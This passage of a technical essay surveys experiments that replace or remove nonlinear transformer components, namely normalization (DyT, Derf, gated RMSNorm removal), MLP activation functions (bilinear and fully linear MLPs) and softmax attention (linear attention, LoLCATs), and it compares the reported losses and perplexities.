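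The idea came from plots of LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in trained image and speech models. For each token, the points lie on a straight line with slope $1/\sigma$. Tokens with larger entries tend to have a larger $\sigma$ and so a flatter line. In the deeper layers, the lines of many tokens together form an S-shaped curve much like tanh. About 99% of the points lie in its nearly straight middle, and the extreme values come from a few entries of the vector.

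The formula for RMSNorm suggests why the curve has this shape. Let $R$ be the length of the vector without entry $k$. Leaving out the gain and $\epsilon$, RMSNorm maps that entry to

$$\frac{\sqrt d\;x_k}{\sqrt{x_k^2+R^2}}.$$

If $R$ were the same for every token, this would be a constant multiple of the S-shaped curve $t/\sqrt{t^2+1}$, where $t=x_k/R$. The curve is the first entry of the pair $(t,1)$ after dividing the pair by its length. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm and proposes a related inverse-square-root function that handles outliers more like normalization does.

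Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of The Pile, once with RMSNorm and once with DyT. The final training loss with DyT was 0.01 higher for the two smaller models and the same for the two larger ones, and average scores on 15 benchmark tasks were identical. The comparison slightly favours DyT, because the researchers tuned the starting value of $\alpha$ for each model size, while the RMSNorm models followed the original recipe. Training was also short for the 70B model, at about three tokens per parameter.

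This is good evidence that large language models can train without dividing by a standard deviation, but not that a linear map could replace the normalization, because tanh is nonlinear. In the 7B model, RMSNorm has one input-dependent number per token, and DyT replaces it with 4,096 separate nonlinear functions. DyT's output also depends on the length of its input. With $\alpha=0.5$, doubling an entry of 0.1 almost doubles the output, from 0.050 to 0.100, while doubling an entry of 10 leaves the output at about 1. A DyT model may therefore contain more nonlinearity than the model it replaces.

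### Linear replacements from the start

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the nonlinearity of tanh matters by removing tanh and keeping only the multiplication by $\alpha$. They trained ViT-B, an image transformer, to classify ImageNet photographs. Without tanh, accuracy reached 61.0% before training diverged. It was 82.5% with tanh and 82.2% with a linear function clipped at a minimum and maximum.

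*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined this boundary more closely in the same image model. Cutting the line off at ±5 kept training stable and gave 82.0% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for LayerNorm. Functions without a limit also worked if they grew slowly enough. One that grows like the logarithm of $x^2$ trained successfully, but one that grows like $|x|^{2/3}$ didn't. Chen, Lu and colleagues attribute the failures to large gradients at the start of training.

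Another result in Zhu and colleagues' paper supports this optimization-based explanation. They compared DyT with σReparam, a method that controls the largest singular value of each weight matrix during training. The matrices are constants after training, so a σReparam model has neither normalization nor a nonlinear substitute for it. It reached 82.5% in ViT-B and 83.0% in the larger ViT-L, against 82.3% and 83.1% with LayerNorm. Evidently, an image transformer can do without LayerNorm's nonlinearity if something else keeps training stable. Methods that only adjust the initial weights did much worse, at 74% to 77% in ViT-B.

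Language models may be more sensitive. In Derf, Chen, Lu and colleagues replaced tanh with the error function, a rescaled version of the $\Phi$ in GELU, and added a learned shift. GPT-2 Small trained on OpenWebText had a validation loss of 2.94 with LayerNorm, 2.97 with DyT and 2.94 with Derf. They tuned the starting value of $\alpha$ for both DyT and Derf.

This equality can disappear when the optimizer changes. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026) compares models trained with Derf and with RMSNorm under two optimizers, the standard AdamW and the newer Muon. Under Muon, Derf's loss was 0.97 nats higher than RMSNorm's, about three times the gap under AdamW. Derf didn't cause exploding gradients, but it fell steadily further behind from about step 200. Compressing the inputs to keep them away from the flat ends of the curve closed about half of the gap, and tuning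 $\alpha$ could also address the problem. Changing the optimizer doesn't change which functions a transformer can represent, so much of normalization's benefit here must come from its effect on training.

*SCALAR* (2025) builds toy language models with DyT in place of LayerNorm because DyT is elementwise, which makes the Jacobian of an MLP block practical to compute. Findings from such models apply to ordinary transformers only if replacing LayerNorm leaves the rest of the computation much the same.

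### Withdrawing normalization during training

Very small language models can train without normalization or any substitute for it. One example is Noa Nabeshima's TinyModel, which trained for three epochs on TinyStoriesV2, a set of simple stories, according to its Hugging Face page. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* describes training larger models this way as very hard or impossible, though partly on hearsay.

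A compromise is to begin with normalization and withdraw it while the model is still learning. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, replace each RMSNorm with a mixture:

$$g\,\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma+(1-g)\,c\,x\odot\tilde\gamma.$$

The first term is ordinary RMSNorm and the second is linear. The gate $g$ stays at 1 for the first 5% of training, while the learning rate rises, and then falls smoothly to 0. When $g$ begins to fall, each layer sets the constant $c$ so that the linear term matches the normalized one as closely as possible. Once $g$ reaches 0, only the linear term remains, and it can be merged into the next weight matrix.

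They trained eight-layer models with 1 to 30 million parameters on TinyStories, with six random seeds for each setting and ordinary RMSNorm models as controls. Removing the normalization inside the blocks raised the validation loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. Removing the final normalization as well raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%, excluding one failed run. These percentages are of the loss, not perplexity, so a 1% rise from 1.5 nats would be 0.015 nats.

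These models have SwiGLU MLPs, which could make errors in the length of the residual stream grow from layer to layer. Any such growth didn't prevent the removal of normalization in models of this size. The result is also stronger evidence than DyT's success that language models can do without normalization's nonlinearity, because the replacement here is linear.

Removing the final normalization required an extra loss term that keeps the lengths of the last residual stream vectors near a fixed target, much like the penalty in Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuning. Without it, the logits grew rapidly, because lengthening the final vector lowers the loss on easy tokens. Kanavalau and colleagues derive the strength of this incentive. If $z_j$ are the logits, $y$ is the correct token and $p_j$ are the predicted probabilities, the loss changes with the vector's relative length at the rate

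$$\sum_j p_jz_j-z_y,$$

which is negative whenever the correct token has the highest logit. With logits of 4, 2 and 0 and the first token correct, it is $3.70-4=-0.30$, so making the vector 1% longer lowers the loss by about 0.003 nats.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) measured the effect of removing only the final RMSNorm, without replacing it, in looped language models, which apply the same layers several times. In a pre-norm model, the loss rose from 2.03 to 2.11, the number of sudden jumps in the loss rose from 0 to 11, and the largest gradient norm rose from 15.7 to 52 million. The 0.08 increase in loss is a poor measure of how much worse the trained model is without RMSNorm's division, because instability during training probably caused much of it.

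*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) tests both replacing LayerNorm from the start of training and removing it afterwards. The model is the size of GPT-2 Small and uses leaky ReLU as its activation function and sparsemax, a relative of softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. The loss on OpenWebText was 3.197 with LayerNorm, 3.318 when a substitute called BandNorm was used from the start, and 3.206 when LayerNorm was removed from the trained model by fine-tuning. The fine-tuning added 1.3 billion tokens of training, which may hide part of the increase in loss from removing LayerNorm. Even so, the loss rose by 0.12 nats with BandNorm and by only 0.01 after fine-tuning, which suggests that LayerNorm matters more for training the model than for the trained model's computation.

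### Bilinear MLPs

In the MLP, one can remove the activation function and keep the nonlinearity. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study gated MLPs with no activation function:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(v)=W_{\text{down}}\big((W_{\text{gate}}v)\odot(W_{\text{up}}v)\big).$$

The name "bilinear" refers to the product, which is linear in either projection if the other is fixed. But both projections have the same input, so the layer is quadratic in $v$. If $r$ and $s$ are the rows of the two matrices that belong to one hidden unit, the unit computes

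$$(r\cdot v)(s\cdot v)=v^\top\big(r\,s^\top\big)v.$$

Reversing the sign of $v$ leaves the result unchanged, which is true of no linear map except the one that always returns zero.

An advantage of this form is that the weights alone give a complete description of the layer. For any output direction, one can add up the matrices $r\,s^\top$, each weighted by how strongly its unit writes along that direction. Swapping rows and columns doesn't change the output, so one can replace the total with a symmetric matrix and decompose it into orthogonal eigenvectors $e_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The output is then

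$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot v)^2.$$

For the product $v_1v_2$, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along $v_1+v_2$ and $v_1-v_2$. The unit's output is positive when the input extends further along the first direction than the second, which happens when $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the same sign, and negative when they have opposite signs. No linear map can make this distinction. Adding biases to the two projections also gives the layer linear terms.

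Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear MLPs with two gated MLPs that have activation functions, ReGLU (which uses ReLU) and SwiGLU (which uses SiLU). They used six-layer models with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories.

| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of epochs | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

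With the same training data, removing SiLU raises the loss by 0.016 nats, which is a 1.6% rise in perplexity. The SwiGLU model reaches the bilinear model's loss in 6% fewer epochs, but its steps take longer, so the difference almost disappears when training time is equal. Pearce and colleagues note that more efficient code could change this.

They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Its activation function, SiLU, is $z$ times the logistic sigmoid of $\beta z$, with $\beta=1$. When $\beta$ is 0, the sigmoid is always ½ and the function becomes linear, $z/2$. They lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million tokens. The final loss was about 0.05 nats higher than that of a control with the same extra training and an unchanged activation function, and the gap was still shrinking.

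A 5% rise in perplexity is small for a change to the activation function in every layer. In Whipp's tests on the same model, replacing a single MLP with a linear map raised perplexity by 15% to 26%, though without fine-tuning. So the exact shape of SiLU seems to matter little if the model is fine-tuned after the change, and the product can supply most of the nonlinearity the MLP needs.

### Fully linear MLPs

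*AERO* (Jha and Reagen, 2024) removed both the activation function and the product for use in private inference, in which a server runs a language model on text it cannot decrypt. Nonlinear operations take a great deal of time and communication under encryption. With 128 input tokens, GPT-2 Small needs 8.2 minutes and 25.3 gigabytes of communication to produce one output token.

They trained models from scratch with different combinations of operations, so the drop in performance from removing LayerNorm can be compared directly with the drop from removing the activation function. The results below are for Pythia-70M on Python code, with texts of 128 tokens. The last column converts the perplexities to nats.

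| Version | Perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm and GELU (original) | 3.51 | |
| LayerNorm and ReLU | 3.59 | 0.022 |
| ReLU without LayerNorm | 3.74 | 0.062 |
| GELU without LayerNorm | 4.09 | 0.151 |
| LayerNorm without an activation function | 4.45 | 0.236 |

Removing the activation function increases the loss more than removing LayerNorm does. With the same data and training recipe, removing LayerNorm increases the loss by 0.15 nats in a model with GELU but only 0.04 nats in one with ReLU, so LayerNorm's contribution depends on the activation function.

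Part of this interaction comes from attention. In GPT-2 Small, Jha and Reagen measured the entropy of each head's attention weights, which is high when a head spreads its attention evenly. Without LayerNorm, 58% of heads in the GELU model were in the top quarter of the entropy range, compared with 23% in the ReLU model. A head that attends to everything equally does little to select information, so removing LayerNorm can damage a model by making its attention less useful.

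They then removed both LayerNorm and the activation function from GPT-2 Small, leaving the softmax in attention (and the product of queries and keys inside it) as the only nonlinearity in the blocks. Freezing the attention patterns is therefore enough to make such a model affine up to the logits. Training this softmax-only model ended in invalid numbers until they added learned factors that scale down the MLP outputs. They also penalized extreme entropies and let each head adjust the sharpness of its softmax, which lowered the loss on code by about 0.08 nats. The table gives perplexities on code and on books.

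| Version | Code, 2.1B tokens | Books, 1.2B tokens | Books, 2.4B tokens | Books, 4.8B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.69 | 25.71 | 23.32 | 21.29 |
| Softmax-only | 3.48 | 33.77 | 30.82 | 28.59 |
| Softmax-only with entropy penalty | 3.21 | 31.54 | 28.70 | 26.55 |

Even the better version has a loss 0.18 nats above the original's on code and 0.20 to 0.22 nats above it on books. The gap doesn't close as the training text quadruples, so slow learning alone probably doesn't explain it. In Balogh's experiment with GPT-2 Medium, making half of the MLPs linear left perplexity 72% higher after brief fine-tuning. Here, with all the MLPs linear and LayerNorm removed, perplexity on books is only 25% higher. The models and texts differ, but training from scratch apparently lets a model compensate much more for the missing operations.

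The gap probably overstates the need for nonlinearity in the MLP, because these models also lost capacity. Without an activation function, the two weight matrices of an MLP are equivalent to a single matrix. In GPT-2 Small, this reduces the number of useful MLP weights per layer from 4.7 million to 0.6 million. A better control would be an ordinary GPT-2 with MLPs narrow enough to have only 0.6 million weights per layer.

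Even the linear MLPs have a role in training, although they add no nonlinearity and each does only what a matrix could do in the finished model. Jha and Reagen could delete the last six of the twelve with perplexity on code rising only from 3.48 to 3.54, but training collapsed when they deleted a seventh.

### Linear attention

Removing the softmax is different again, because the usual replacement, linear attention, isn't linear in its input. Ordinary attention weights a source token in proportion to $\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)$, leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Linear attention uses a product $\psi(q_i)\cdot\psi(k_j)$ instead, where $\psi$ is some function applied to each vector separately. The output at position $i$ is

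$$\frac{\sum_{j\le i}\big(\psi(q_i)\cdot\psi(k_j)\big)v_j}{\sum_{j\le i}\psi(q_i)\cdot\psi(k_j)}=\frac{\big(\sum_{j\le i}v_j\,\psi(k_j)^\top\big)\psi(q_i)}{\psi(q_i)\cdot\sum_{j\le i}\psi(k_j)}.$$

The sums over earlier tokens on the right-hand side don't depend on the query, so a model can store them and update them once per token. The total work then grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The word "linear" refers to this growth.

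The products of queries, keys and values remain. In the simplest version, $\psi$ changes nothing and there is no denominator. Suppose further that each token is a single number and that queries, keys and values are all equal to it. The output at the second of two tokens is then

$$x_2\,(x_1^2+x_2^2).$$

This is 0 at $(1,0)$, 1 at $(0,1)$ and 2 at $(1,1)$, so it fails additivity, and doubling both tokens multiplies the output by 8. This form of attention lacks the exponential, which lets a head concentrate on one token. Scores of 6 and 3 give weights in a ratio of 20 to 1 under softmax, but 2 to 1 if the scores are used directly as weights. The choice of $\psi$ largely determines how much of this selectivity linear attention can recover.

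*LoLCATs* (2024) converts trained models in two steps. First it trains linear attention layers to minimize the squared error between their outputs and those of the softmax layers they replace. Then it fine-tunes the model to recover lost quality, using low-rank adaptation, which adds small trainable corrections to the weight matrices. The method trains only 0.2% as many parameters as earlier methods and uses 0.4% as many training tokens, and it made conversion feasible for Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters.

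On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LoLCATs closed about 78% of the gap that earlier conversion methods left between the converted models and the originals, given the same computing budget. If an earlier method lost 10 points, LoLCATs would lose about 2.2. This is a relative measure on one benchmark, so it can't be compared with the losses in nats for MLPs and normalization. Because the first step copies the behaviour of layers that learned with softmax, a successful conversion shows that a model can largely do without the exponential after training, but not that it could have learned the same attention without it.

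Some newer designs, such as the hybrid models that Su and colleagues studied, combine layers that use softmax attention with layers that don't. A good result from such a model is evidence that most layers don't need a softmax, but the remaining softmax layers may be performing the sharp selection that the model needs.
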